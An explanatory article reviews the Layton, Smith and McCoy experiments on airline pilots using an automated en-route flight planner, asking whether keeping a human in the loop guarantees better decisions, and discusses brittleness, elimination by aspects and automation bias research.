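# Does Keeping a Human in the Loop Guarantee Better Decisions? The Evidence from Flight Planning

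## Why is a person kept in the loop of an automated planner?

An automated planner is software that searches for the plan, such as a route, that best meets stated goals and limits. Because it can fail, designers usually keep a human in the loop, which means a person must make or approve the decision before it takes effect. In the early 1990s Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy, who studied how people work with computers in aviation, tested this precaution on 30 airline pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline employees who plan and monitor flights from the ground.

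### The flight plan and the people who change it

A flight plan sets out an aircraft's route and its altitude on each part of it. The route is a chain of waypoints (fixed navigational points) connected by jet routes, which *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes as highways in the sky. In the United States, jet routes run from 18,000 to about 45,000 feet and have names such as J12 (Federal Aviation Administration [FAA], *ENR 3.5 Other Routes*). The high-altitude network now also includes Q-routes, which the FAA's *ENR 3.2* lists beside the jet routes. Q-routes serve aircraft that do not need to fly from one radio beacon to the next.

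The parts of the plan affect one another through fuel. The route determines which winds the aircraft meets, and those winds affect how much fuel it burns. As it burns fuel it gets lighter and can climb higher, where the winds and fuel consumption are different again. The plan also needs fuel for taxiing, for circling near a busy airport and for diverting to another one, with 45 minutes' worth left on landing. Munro and Mogford, in *Managing variability*, watched dispatchers at three US airlines do this work and found that they revisited fuel more than anything else, because changing almost any other item meant recalculating it. Dispatchers can't avoid this by loading extra fuel every time, because the added weight reduces the allowance for passengers and cargo.

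The whole plan depends on predictions about weather, passenger loads and delays, and some of them turn out wrong after take-off. A storm may move, traffic may hold the aircraft below its planned altitude, a runway may close, or a passenger may fall ill. Crews make small changes to their plans all the time and large ones often. En-route flight planning means changing the route, altitude or destination of an aircraft already in the air, and it requires three parties.

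A simulator flight in *Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith and McCoy, 1991) shows how the roles of pilots, controllers and dispatchers fit together. Fifteen minutes after take-off, the crew asked to climb from 25,000 to 29,000 feet. Air traffic control refused because other aircraft were in the way. The pilots estimated that staying low would burn perhaps 500 extra pounds of fuel, checked the winds ahead, and chose a later point to ask again. They said they should tell their dispatcher, but put it off. The controller could see the surrounding traffic, while the pilots knew their own fuel and weather. If they had called the dispatcher, he or she might have done anything from noting the change to finding them another airport.

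US regulations divide the responsibility similarly. Under *Subpart T—Flight Operations* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, the captain and the dispatcher share responsibility for planning a flight before departure. The dispatcher then monitors the flight and must cancel or replan it if either the dispatcher or the captain believes it cannot continue safely as planned. The captain is in command in the air and, in an emergency, may depart from the rules as far as safety requires.

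### How an automated planner works

To hand this task to a computer, a designer has to write it down as a search problem. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, give the ingredients:

- a model of the world, which holds the aircraft's position, weight and fuel, the present and forecast weather, the state of the airports and the paths of other aircraft;
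- the available changes, namely a new altitude, speed, route or destination;
- constraints, some of them hard (an aircraft cannot land on a runway that is too short) and some soft (controllers reserve 33,000 feet for eastbound flights, but may let a westbound one use it when the sky is empty);
- a goal, by which the software ranks one possible plan above another.

The goal of flight planning is hard to specify. Safety, fuel, time and comfort all count, and Smith and McCoy could not say exactly how experienced planners trade one against another. An automated planner therefore solves a simpler problem than the one the crew faces. For example, Layton and his co-authors built an experimental tool, the Flight-Planning Test Bed, in which the user sets the destination and the maximum turbulence and precipitation allowed. The computer then returns the shortest route to the destination within those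 limits.

In effect, the software removes from the map every stretch of jet route with too much forecast rain or turbulence, then finds the shortest path through what remains. It gives no preference to routes that stay farther from bad weather, so it will choose a route that passes just outside a storm over a longer one that stays fifty miles away.

### Brittleness

Engineers call a system brittle if it tends to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. The planner just described has a weakness of this kind. It "treated forecasts as reality", as Layton and colleagues write, because its model contained a forecast but no measure of how far off the forecast might be.

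Suppose an aircraft can fly through a gap between two storms or take a detour around both. The gap is forecast to stay open, which would save ten minutes, but such forecasts are wrong one time in five. When the gap closes, the aircraft must turn back and arrives 70 minutes later than it would have by the detour. Over five flights the gap saves 40 minutes and loses 70, so the detour is the better policy, even ignoring the danger of being near a closing storm. A planner that treats the forecast as certain counts a ten-minute saving on every flight and always recommends the gap. A faster computer or a more thorough search would not help, because the recommendation is already correct for the problem the software was given, which left out the chance that the forecast is wrong.

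Smith and McCoy list four ways in which designers end up with a planner that fails. They may not think of a situation. They may think of it but misjudge how the software will respond. They may knowingly build something imperfect because they lack the time, money or technique to do better. Or they may understand the problem but make a mistake in specifying the design. Programmers can then add further errors. The forecast example is an imperfection that designers accept knowingly. It still fits a definition of brittleness in terms of surprise, because a designer can know that the software ignores forecast error without knowing on which flights this will matter.

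In 1994 Layton and his co-authors judged that full automation of en-route planning would be infeasible for the foreseeable future, because no workable method existed for reasoning about such uncertain events or for weighing safety against cost and comfort. They were judging the technology of the time. A planner that weighed forecast errors properly would avoid the failure in the storm example, but it could still be brittle, because its designers could have left out something else.

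### The safety-valve argument

One reason for having a person approve the plan is legal. Before a US airline flight departs, the captain and a dispatcher must both sign its dispatch release, the document that authorises the flight, and under eCFR's *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release* they may sign only if both believe that it can be made safely. This rule settles who answers for the decision. Whether their review makes the decision any better is a separate matter, and the usual case for thinking so is an argument about errors. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call the person in the loop the typical "safety valve" for a brittle system. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

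1. The planner will sometimes produce a poor plan.
2. An expert who reviews the plan will notice that it is poor.
3. The expert will choose something better.
4. Therefore, with an expert in the loop, poor plans will not take effect.

Hardly anyone disputes that automated planners sometimes fail. Smith and McCoy observe that keeping a person in the loop "would be silly" if a planner were perfect, always available and always on time. So far, the argument only has to assume that failures are common or serious enough to justify paying someone to look for them.

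It is a much larger assumption that the expert will notice an error, because the expert must know something the planner doesn't. This is often the case. Smith, Layton and McCoy point out in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems* that some information reaches only the crew, such as what they can see from the cockpit and what other pilots report by radio. But they add that other information is easier for the computer to get or process. The crew may well miss an error that shows up only in that information.

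The expert must also apply that knowledge at the right moment. At the airlines that Munro and Mogford visited, dispatchers planned some flights while following others, and tracked them on a spreadsheet with an average of 27 columns per flight. When the expected weight of an aircraft changed, the only visible sign was a different number in one cell, and the dispatcher was often busy with something else. Although the dispatchers were experienced and knew exactly what to look for, they still needed to copy the old figure into a notes field so that they could compare the two at a glance.

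The argument also assumes that the planner's suggestion does not change the expert's judgement. A reviewer who sees the suggestion before forming a view of the weather may assess the weather differently. One risk is automation bias, the tendency to give a computer's advice more weight than the available evidence warrants.

An expert who notices a problem can choose a better plan only if one exists, the expert can find it in the time available, and the other parties allow it. Another crew in the simulator study spotted a storm on their route 54 minutes into the flight and asked to go north of it. Although they had used their expertise well, well over an hour later they were looking at the same weather, with less than 20 miles between two storms, and complaining that they had asked for the northern route long before. Even without such delays, finding a good route can be hard because there are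 many possible paths and, as Smith and McCoy note, people can generate only so many in a given time.

The argument also assumes, without stating it, that the expert will leave good plans alone. It covers only the flights on which the planner fails, but the expert can change the plan on every other flight too, and may make it worse.

Some designers give people more of the work so that they will be more likely to notice anything unusual, on the theory that someone who has to build the plan will stay alert. Layton and his co-authors describe this approach and respond, "People make errors, too." They argue that a design has to allow for mistakes by both the designer and the user, and weigh one against the other.

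### Three claims and three baselines

"A human in the loop leads to better decisions" can mean at least three different things, and they need very different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a person *can* help, meaning that on some flight a reviewer replaces a poor plan with a better one. A single example proves this, and it is surely true. A stronger claim is that a person helps *on average*, so that over many flights the reviewer's corrections outweigh the reviewer's mistakes. Establishing this requires counting both across a realistic mix of situations, because a reviewer who is valuable in stormy weather may add little or even do harm on a clear day. The strongest claim is that a person *guarantees* a better decision, or at least an acceptable one, every time. No run of successes can prove this, because a single counterexample would refute it.

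The conclusion of the safety-valve argument, read literally, is a guarantee. Layton and his co-authors concede that its extreme form is a "straw man", and few engineers would defend it in those words, but people can still rely on it. A designer who knows that a planner ignores forecast error, and releases the planner anyway because a pilot will check the route, is counting on the pilot to catch that error more or less every time.

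"Better" also implies a comparison, so testing the claims requires comparing the person alone, the planner alone (its suggestion carried out without human review), and the two together. Smith and McCoy come close to this. They urge designers to ask how the computer will perform in each type of situation and how different people will perform with it, and they warn that people planning on their own are fallible too.

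Leaving out a baseline can change a study's conclusion. Suppose that on 100 flights the planner alone would produce ten poor plans. A reviewer corrects seven of these but turns three good plans into poor ones, leaving six poor plans in total. Review has helped on average, but it has not guaranteed better decisions, since three flights are worse off. Now suppose that the same person, working without the planner, would have produced five poor plans. The two together then do better than the planner alone but slightly worse than the person alone. The partnership might still be worth having if it saved enough time or fuel, but a study that compared it only with the planner would not show that there was a trade-off to consider.

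In practice, hardly anyone plans an airline flight without some help from a computer. In the experiment with 30 pilots, the closest baseline to a person working alone was a pilot who drew every route himself while the software calculated the fuel, the times and the best altitudes.

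## What did the pilots do in the flight-planning experiment?

Layton and colleagues gave 30 airline pilots the same four weather problems and varied how much of the planning the computer did. Ten pilots drew every route themselves, ten could also ask the computer to search for one, and ten found a computer-suggested route already on the screen. The computer's suggestion was sound in three of the problems. For the other, the researchers chose weather that would lead the computer to suggest a bad route, to see which pilots would accept it.

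### The test bed

The Flight-Planning Test Bed grew out of earlier fieldwork. Smith and McCoy interviewed pilots, controllers and dispatchers, and surveyed 136 pilots about problems they had encountered with en-route planning. Smith and colleagues also analysed how five airline crews worked in a flight simulator. The difficulties they found included noticing trouble too late and fixating on a potentially dangerous plan, so the researchers knew before the experiment that crews also make planning mistakes with ordinary equipment.

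The tool ran on a Macintosh computer with two colour screens. The left screen showed a map of the continental United States with the aircraft and up to four possible routes. Pilots could lay weather over the map, including fronts, clouds, winds and radar pictures of the storms with their intensity, height and direction of movement. For each of these, they could see current conditions or a forecast for one hour ahead. The forecast also showed where the aircraft would be on each route at that time.

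The right screen held a spreadsheet-like flight log with a column for each leg of the route. Each column showed times, fuel, altitudes and a one-word summary of the worst turbulence on that leg, which the pilot could click to read reports from other aircraft. A strip along the bottom compared the routes by arrival time, flying time, distance and fuel left at the destination. The time and fuel figures took the winds into account, so a pilot who had drawn two routes could see which was faster or used less fuel without opening the wind map.

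Smith and McCoy gave the simulated aircraft the speeds and fuel consumption of a Boeing 757, so that the figures would match what airline pilots expected. They also tested the screens in several stages, because a clumsy interface could have hidden the effects they wanted to measure. In 1991 they believed the tool's design concepts were the most advanced of any flight-planning system in the world, and developers from Northwest, Southwest and American Airlines came to try it. The tool was new to the pilots, but crude equipment is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

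### Three ways of sharing the work

Each of the three designs added a feature to the one before it, so all 30 pilots had the same weather data and could draw their own routes.

In the sketching design, the pilot built a route by clicking one waypoint after another. The software accepted a leg only if a jet route connected the two points. It then worked out the altitudes and speeds that would burn the least fuel and filled in the log. Pilots in a real cockpit can also ask air traffic control for a direct heading, so the pilots in the experiment understood that their route was a general solution and that the aircraft might fly a slightly different path.

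The constraints design added a search for the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and precipitation. If the software found no such route, it notified the pilot. He could search as often as he liked with different limits, or ignore the search and draw a route himself.

In the automatic design, the software ran this search by itself as soon as it detected a problem with the original route. It always used the strictest limits (no turbulence and no precipitation) and kept the original destination. The original route appeared in green and the suggested route in orange. The experimenter explained which limits had produced the orange route and added, "You may accept either of these plans or develop your own." The pilot could also change the limits and run the search again.

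### The pilots and the procedure

The pilots, all men from eight major airlines, volunteered for a paid three-hour session. They had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots (ranging from 1,200 to 28,000) and 1,800 hours in military aircraft. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each design. The researchers found no apparent link between a pilot's performance and his experience with either flying or computers. A companion report with almost the same title, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers.

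Training took about half of the session. Every pilot then worked through the same four cases in the same order. The experimenter read out a short description of each flight and asked the pilot to decide what the aircraft should do. The pilots thought aloud while a video camera recorded them and the test bed logged each action and its time.

In a debriefing afterwards, the pilots evaluated the full range of possible routes for every case, including routes they had not explored. The researchers could therefore compare each pilot's choice with his later opinion of it. The task ended when the pilot chose a route, so nobody learned how the weather would have developed.

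Layton and his co-authors predicted that the sketchers would have trouble finding the paths that saved time and fuel in the first three cases, because there were so many possible paths. They also expected pilots who received an automatic suggestion to explore fewer alternatives and to think less about whether the forecast might be wrong.

### Case 1: how much room to leave

The first flight was five minutes out of Portland, Oregon, bound for Northbrook, near Chicago. The dispatcher had planned a southerly route to avoid a weather front, but the front had also moved south and produced a solid line of thunderstorms across the path. The storms reached 37,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. There was a gap between two storm cells, but the forecast showed it closing, so the aircraft had to go around.

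All 30 pilots went north of the storm, which was also more direct than the original route. Nine of the ten pilots with the constraints design and nine of the ten with the automatic design chose the computer's route, which ran close to the edge of the storm. Only two of the ten sketchers chose it, while six chose a more cautious route that stayed farther north.

The two kinds of route separated at a waypoint labelled DPR, where the pilot could start turning south towards the destination or continue north of the storm. Some of the sketchers who continued north talked about the forecast as they planned. One wondered what would happen if the system moved farther north, and another wanted to see "how much further north we could go". A pilot with the constraints design asked the computer for a route with no turbulence or precipitation, saw that the result was shorter than the original and left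 plenty of fuel, and selected it without saying anything about what the storm might do.

The sketchers also explored more routes. Four of them drew complete routes on both sides of the storm, while none of the other 20 pilots explored more than one side in detail. Six sketchers worked out more than one specific route, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups. Half of the pilots with the automatic design never displayed the jet routes, so they judged the orange line without seeing which other legs were available.

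The sketchers did not necessarily plan better. Layton and colleagues considered both the computer's route and the more cautious ones reasonable. Two sketchers, working by hand, left the original route at the second possible turning point instead of the first, which burned more fuel, whereas the computer's search picked an efficient turning point automatically.

The researchers had expected forecast uncertainty to matter in Case 3, but they had not foreseen that it would lead sketchers to a different route in Case 1, even though their general prediction implied it. They admitted that, as designers, they had not thought enough about what uncertain weather would mean for that flight, which was the same oversight the pilots in the automatic group had made.

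### Case 2: the detour with the headwind

Eight minutes into a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, another solid line of thunderstorms blocked the way. The pilot could go around it to the north or to the south. Routes that avoided all the forecast storms and turbulence were about the same length on either side, though the southern detour looked shorter because the southern storm cell looked smaller. The northern route was better because it had tailwinds, while the southern route had headwinds.

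Four of the ten pilots with the sketching design chose southern routes, which used about 3% more fuel than the northern route and took about eight minutes longer. One pilot with the constraints design also chose a southern route, and none with the automatic design did.

Three of the sketchers had not looked at the wind map, which Layton and his co-authors give as one reason for the southern choices. One of them looked at the fronts and the radar, drew a southern route, checked it for turbulence and accepted it without drawing anything to the north. Opening the map did not always help, because a number of pilots did not know how to read wind direction or strength from it.

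Failure to explore can't fully explain why four of the ten sketchers went south. Eight of the ten worked out routes on both sides, so at least two of those four must also have drawn a northern route. These pilots had the time and fuel figures for both routes on the right-hand screen. Either their northern route was less efficient than the computer's, or they preferred the southern one for some other reason.

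The pilots with the constraints design looked at the winds even less. Only three of the ten opened the wind map, compared with seven in each of the other groups, yet nine of the ten went north. The search probably helped them, though this may have been partly luck. Layton and colleagues say it looked for the shortest route within the limits. If so, it ignored the wind, and the slightly shorter of two nearly equal detours happened to have the tailwind. In their earlier progress report, Smith and McCoy say the search minimised fuel, in which case it would have taken the wind into account.

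### Case 3: the gap between two storms

The third flight was two minutes out of Cheyenne, Wyoming, heading south to San Antonio, Texas. This time the thunderstorms covered a large area, with tops from 28,000 to 43,000 feet. One of the tallest was directly on the planned route, well above the aircraft's ceiling of 33,000 feet. The forecast was for the storms to move north and slightly east and merge. The researchers based the storm pattern on real data from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research.

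The pilot could go around the storms to the west or to the east, and both ways had problems. The poor eastern route avoided the storms near the start of the flight but met more severe ones later. It passed between two large, severe cells and came extremely close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and the two cells could well have merged while the aircraft was flying between them.

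The computer suggested this eastern route when the limits were no turbulence and no precipitation. When the limits allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, it suggested a western route instead. The eastern route still met these looser limits, so if the search returned the shortest permissible route, the western one must have been shorter. The strict limits had excluded the western route because of light turbulence or light rain, yet they allowed a route between two severe storms because the forecast map showed a clear strip there.

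Layton and colleagues attribute the poor suggestion to the software treating forecasts as certain. The default limits also contributed, because the same software produced a better route with looser limits. Pilots with the automatic design always saw the eastern route first. To get a western route, they had to change the limits or draw one themselves.

All 30 pilots looked at the radar, and eight of them chose the poor eastern route: one with the sketching design, three with the constraints design and four with the automatic design. With ten pilots in each group, chance could produce differences this large.

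With the constraints design, the first suggestion depended on the limits the pilot entered. One pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, received the western route and took it. Another allowed neither and received the eastern route. He checked it for turbulence, looked at the weather again, and drew a western route by hand. He raised the altitude of one leg to get above some moderate turbulence and tried a second western version, but settled on his first, noting that he might have to change it later as the weather developed. He had rejected a poor suggestion, as the human is supposed to do under the safety-valve argument.

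Four pilots with the automatic design accepted the computer's poor route, but at least three of them must have explored an alternative first. Nine of the ten pilots in this group explored more than one direction in detail, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the pilots with the constraints design. One of the four who accepted the poor route drew a western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, and went back to the computer's suggestion. In the debriefing he said he would prefer to go west.

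Other pilots also changed their minds. Smith and McCoy report that the four pilots with the automatic design who took the eastern route concluded in the debriefing that it was a very poor choice. Because the task had no outcome to measure, without the pilots' judgment there would be only the researchers' opinion that the route was poor. The simulator crew who had unsuccessfully asked for a northern route felt the same about the gap they ended up facing: "There's no way we're going to fly into that."

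The sketcher who chose the poor eastern route had seen no suggestion. He was the same pilot who had gone south in Case 2 without checking the winds. This time he spent a fair amount of time on the weather, then chose his route waypoint by waypoint through the gap between the two storms. He too said in the debriefing that the western route was clearly better.

Other sketchers struggled in different ways. Two made six attempts each before settling on a route. Another tried several detours and chose one far to the west, behind the whole storm system, after noting that Albuquerque, El Paso and Dallas could serve as alternative destinations. One pilot planned a route east around the entire storm that needed 24% more fuel than the western route. He is not counted among the eight because he avoided the gap, but his plan was still a bad one. The count of eight therefore understates how much trouble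 the sketchers had with this case.

### Case 4: a rule of thumb against three minutes

In the last case, the flight was 19 minutes out of Albuquerque on its way to New Orleans, with a single thunderstorm ahead near Dallas. Pilots normally try to pass upwind of a storm because it tends to drift away from them. This storm was moving slowly northeast, so they would normally go south. The computer suggested the shorter northern route. The southern route took three minutes longer and burned 368 pounds (about 2%) more fuel.

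A third option was to fly over the storm at 33,000 feet. The top of the storm was at 28,000 feet, but the aircraft would still meet turbulence at 33,000, and the storm could grow quickly.

Pilots within each group disagreed about the route. With the sketching design, five went north, four went south and one flew over the top. The pilots with the constraints design split the same way. With the automatic design, seven went north, two went south and one flew over the top. The computer had suggested going north, but two extra pilots are too few to show that the suggestion influenced them.

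Individual pilots gave good reasons for opposite choices. One sketcher drew both routes, noticed the storm was moving north, and still went north because the storm was isolated and that route used the least fuel. The pilot who had rejected the eastern route in Case 3 initially thought either side would do. He then considered flying over the storm, ran the search again with looser limits, and got the northern route a second time. After thinking about how far the forecast might be wrong and what he would have to give up to be safe, he went south.

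Layton and colleagues concluded that there was no objective way to say which of these pilots was right. Some wanted to save time and fuel, while a third of the 30 thought the extra safety of the southern route was worth using more of both. In a case like this, we can't tell whether pilots are improving the computer's plans by counting how many of them overrule it.

### The four cases side by side

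| Case | Computer's suggestion | Quality of the suggestion | Sketching design (10 pilots) | Constraints design (10 pilots) | Automatic design (10 pilots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | North, close to the storm | Reasonable and fuel-efficient | 2 chose it; 8 chose other northern routes, 6 of them more cautious | 9 chose it; 1 chose another northern route | 9 chose it; 1 chose another northern route |
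| 2. Oakland to Joliet | North | Good: about 3% less fuel and 8 minutes faster than going south | 6 north, 4 south | 9 north, 1 south | 10 north |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | East, between two severe storms (west if the pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation) | Eastern route poor; western route better | 1 chose the poor eastern route; 9 chose others | 3 chose the poor eastern route; 7 chose others | 4 chose the poor eastern route; 6 chose others |
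| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | North | Acceptable: about 2% less fuel than going south, but downwind of the storm | 5 north, 4 south, 1 over the storm | 5 north, 4 south, 1 over the storm | 7 north, 2 south, 1 over the storm |

Layton and colleagues judged every plan the pilots chose in Cases 1, 2 and 4 to be acceptable, although some used more time or fuel than others. They considered all three versions of the test bed successful overall, and the pilots liked it. One wished his airline had something similar. Another said that using it was "like delegating responsibility", which he meant as praise.

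Case 2 gives a reason to want the computer's help, since most of the pilots who missed the faster route were drawing by hand. In Case 3, the computer showed a poor plan to all ten pilots with the automatic design. Six rejected it, so review did prevent some poor plans from taking effect. The other four approved it, even though they had the same information and the same freedom to choose another route.

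Layton and his co-authors concluded from Case 3 that having a human in the loop "does not ensure that poor solutions will be avoided". They based this on the sketcher who drew the poor eastern route. He had done all the route-finding, so his choice couldn't be blamed on inattention while a machine did the work. The researchers therefore rejected the simple remedy of giving people more to do. They noted that having to draw the routes was associated with fewer poor plans in this case, but that keeping a person involved guaranteed neither a wider search nor a satisfactory plan.

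## Why did pilots accept a plan they had the means to reject?

Four of the ten pilots with the automatic design accepted the poor eastern route in Case 3, although they could have drawn or searched for another. Layton and colleagues studied recordings of the pilots thinking aloud and concluded that simple trust in the computer could not explain this. They pointed instead to how pilots looked at and compared routes. Psychologists who study automation bias give trust a larger role and have their own experiments to support that view.

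### Choosing the next leg

Layton and colleagues trace the sketchers' more cautious routes in Case 1 to a single decision at the waypoint DPR (Dupree, South Dakota). A sketcher had to pick the next leg there himself, either to Redwood Falls, Minnesota, or to Sioux Falls, South Dakota, which was closer to the forecast storm. To choose, he zoomed in on that part of the map, where he could see how close the Sioux Falls leg came to the storm. The researchers argue that he then began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

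Pilot S1 had a similar thought about a route south of the storm. (The researchers gave each pilot a letter for his design and a number.) While drawing the route, he remarked that the storm "could move a little further south" and shifted the route to allow for it, though he eventually chose to go north.

The pilots who received a finished route usually judged it on the map of the whole country. Pilot C3, who had the constraints design, had decided to go north before he ran the search, and he found that the result "looks like about what I would have in mind". Pilot A9, who had the automatic design, was more thorough. According to the longer account by Smith and colleagues, he compared the suggested route with the original on time and fuel, looked at the radar and the winds, and considered the passengers' comfort. He concluded, "I really can't see any better way I could plan it right now." But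 the original route went through heavy storms, so almost any detour would have looked good by comparison. He could compare the two routes without examining how much room the new one left at the edge of the storm.

Smith and colleagues divide planning into generating options and evaluating them, and argue that an automatic suggestion affects both. A9 fits this description, since he drew no route of his own in Case 1 and so had only the original route to compare with the computer's.

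The explanation matches what the pilots said, but the data on which displays they opened only partly support it. Nine of the ten pilots with the constraints design displayed the jet routes in Case 1, so they could see which other legs were available, but nine of the ten still took the route close to the storm. Perhaps a pilot starts to doubt the forecast only after he has to choose between two legs himself, though two of the sketchers did that and still chose the close route.

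### Rejecting a route for one fault

In Case 3, Layton and colleagues blame a different habit, called elimination by aspects. A person who chooses this way takes one criterion at a time and discards every option that fails it, until only one option is left. Amos Tversky, the psychologist who proposed the theory in 1972, assumed that the order of the criteria varies by chance, but that criteria the person cares about more are more likely to come first. The method saves effort because the person doesn't have to weigh a gain on one criterion against a loss on another, but it can eliminate the best option because of a single fault.

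To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a pilot gives a weight of 3 to avoiding severe storms, 2 to smooth air and 1 to a short route. The western route is short and avoids the severe storms, while the eastern route offers only smooth air. If the pilot added up the weights, he would always go west, by 4 to 2. Under Tversky's theory, the chance that he considers a criterion first is its share of the total weight, so he considers smooth air first one time in three. When he does, he rejects the western route at once and goes east, although the western route is better by his own values.

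This could explain why A9 and others chose the eastern route but preferred the western one in the debriefing. When the experimenter asked them to evaluate all the routes for a case, they had a reason to consider every criterion together. A pilot could then prefer a different route without having changed his view of what mattered.

A9, who drew a western route in Case 3 but went back to the computer's suggestion, seems to have used elimination by aspects. He first compared the suggested route with the original, before looking at any weather. He then discarded his own route, through Amarillo, Texas, and Roswell, New Mexico, because of forecast turbulence alone, and he had no third route in mind.

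Pilot A9 gave up the route because of turbulence, which was a weak reason. The turbulence reached only 29,000 feet and the aircraft could fly at 33,000, although the aircraft might have had to descend through some of it later. Pilot C8, who overruled the computer's eastern route, responded to similar turbulence by raising one leg of his route above it. He also tried to find out what was causing it and compared the two directions again.

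A9 also chose a criterion that favoured the computer's route. The computer had already excluded routes through forecast turbulence or precipitation, so its suggestion was certain to pass a check for either. Checking the same turbulence forecast again could not show a pilot the real danger, which was that the two storms might merge.

Layton and colleagues report that several pilots with the automatic design went through the same steps as A9, rejecting the western route on one criterion and then accepting the eastern route by default. They gave no sign of having considered how uncertain the weather around that route was.

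### How one pilot reached the same route unaided

Pilot S6, the sketcher who chose the poor eastern route, had no suggested route and built his own one waypoint at a time. From Pueblo, Colorado, he considered going to Tucumcari, New Mexico, or to Amarillo, and chose Amarillo because it was farther from a storm west of Tucumcari. From Amarillo he considered Wichita Falls and Abilene, both in Texas, or turning back west to Tucumcari. He chose Wichita Falls, which put his route between the two severe storms. He never compared the eastern route as a whole with a western one. When he finished drawing his route, he said he would fly it.

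Layton and colleagues call this elimination by aspects too, treating each choice of waypoint as an aspect. The term fits only loosely, because Tversky's theory is about choosing among complete options, and S6 never had a complete western route to eliminate. His method is closer to what computer scientists call greedy search, which means repeatedly taking the next step that looks best without checking the overall result.

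S6's mistake complicates the lesson of Case 1, where drawing leg by leg made many sketchers more cautious. The storm in Case 1 was beside a leg they had to choose, so they saw it when they zoomed in. In Case 3, S6 zoomed in around Denver, saw moderate storms just south of Pueblo, and turned east to avoid them. The severe storms were hundreds of miles farther along his route. Close attention to the next leg helps when the danger is near that leg, but it can distract a pilot from a larger danger later in the flight.

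### Reading the wrong weather map

S6 made another mistake when he turned east. The one-hour forecast showed storms south of Pueblo, but the current weather map showed none there. He was two minutes out of Cheyenne and would have passed Pueblo in about half an hour, well before the time the forecast described.

Some pilots planned the first part of the flight from the forecast map when they should have used the current one, and appeared not to realise which they were looking at. Layton and colleagues call this disorientation. The forecast display showed the aircraft in its predicted position, but this clue was easy to miss. The researchers say disorientation led one pilot, S6, to overlook the best route completely.

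Disorientation is a different problem from trusting a suggestion too much. S6 had the right information but misread it, and he would have been just as likely to misread it if the test bed had never recommended a route. The researchers expected such mistakes to become more common as airlines gave their planners more kinds of data.

S6 both misread the map and planned one leg at a time, so it is impossible to tell from his record which did more harm. If he had been looking at the current map, he would have had no reason to avoid the area south of Pueblo. He might then have gone west without comparing the two directions, and his method would have looked adequate.

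### Was it overreliance?

The pilots may have accepted a poor suggestion because they trusted the computer and didn't check. If so, they should have shown little interest in other routes. The table shows how many of the ten pilots with each design explored routes in more than one direction in detail.

| Case | Sketching design | Constraints design | Automatic design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | 4 | 0 | 0 |
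| 2. Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In Case 1, none of the pilots with the automatic design explored a second direction, as we would expect if they simply trusted the computer. In Case 3, nine of the ten did, far more than with either of the other designs, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These pilots may have checked more because Case 3 was harder and the weather looked dangerous. Practice could also have contributed, because every pilot worked through the cases in the same order. But the pilots with the other two designs had the same practice, and their exploration did not rise steadily.

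The comparison with the sketchers is a little unfair, because a pilot with the automatic design started with one detour on the screen and needed only one more to have explored two directions, while a sketcher had to draw both. Even so, most of the pilots who accepted the poor route had explored another direction first.

Layton and colleagues therefore reject "overreliance" as an explanation. They call the label "rather shallow" because it describes what happened without explaining how. A comparison of two pilots in Case 3 supports their view. C3 took the western route that the computer suggested for looser limits, and nobody would accuse him of overreliance, although the other pilot, A9, did more to explore alternatives. Applying the word only to A9 would just record that A9 received the poor suggestion.

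The researchers mainly wanted findings that designers could use. A designer who hears that pilots rely too much on a tool learns only that they should rely on it less. Designers can do more with the finding that pilots begin to doubt a forecast when they have to choose a leg close to a storm, because they can design the tool so that pilots have to make that choice.

The researchers' own approach explains each result by how a particular design interacts with a particular scenario, but such an explanation can be made to fit almost any result afterwards. They explained Case 1, for example, only after they had seen the data. They recognised this weakness and recommended that designers write down in advance what users might think and do in each scenario.

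Smith and colleagues (1997) emphasise the timing of the recommendation. If it arrives while a person is still working out the problem, it can affect how they understand the situation as well as how they evaluate the alternatives. Asking them to check the recommendation carefully afterwards may then be too late, because they will check it against an understanding that it has already shaped.

*Making Brittle Technologies Useful* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2017) then looked more broadly at how people perform when a technology goes beyond what it can do competently. In a 2018 chapter of the same name, listed in his *Personal favorites from our work at OSU*, Smith extended his criticism to "compliance", another common label for following a computer's advice, and argued for explanations based on attention, perception, memory and problem-solving. One of his 2017 co-authors was Kathleen Mosier,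 a psychologist whose research supplies the main rival explanation.

### The evidence for automation bias

Mosier and her colleague Linda Skitka describe automation bias as using a computer's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. The bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the computer did not point it out, and errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice even though better information is available. Accepting the poor eastern route would be an error of commission. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy report from Georgetown University, links the bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

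In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a set of gauges in a simulated flying task. Some students had a computer aid that also monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. Students without it did better at monitoring, because those with it tended to miss events that it failed to announce. Students with the aid also followed some recommendations that contradicted their training and the gauges, which were always accurate.

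Professional pilots made similar errors. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) showed airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine instruments were normal. The pilots said in a questionnaire that such a warning would not be enough on its own to establish a fire, but in the simulator they shut the engine down. Some later remembered other signs of fire that had never been there. Like A9, these pilots gave a better answer when asked about the problem separately than when dealing with it.

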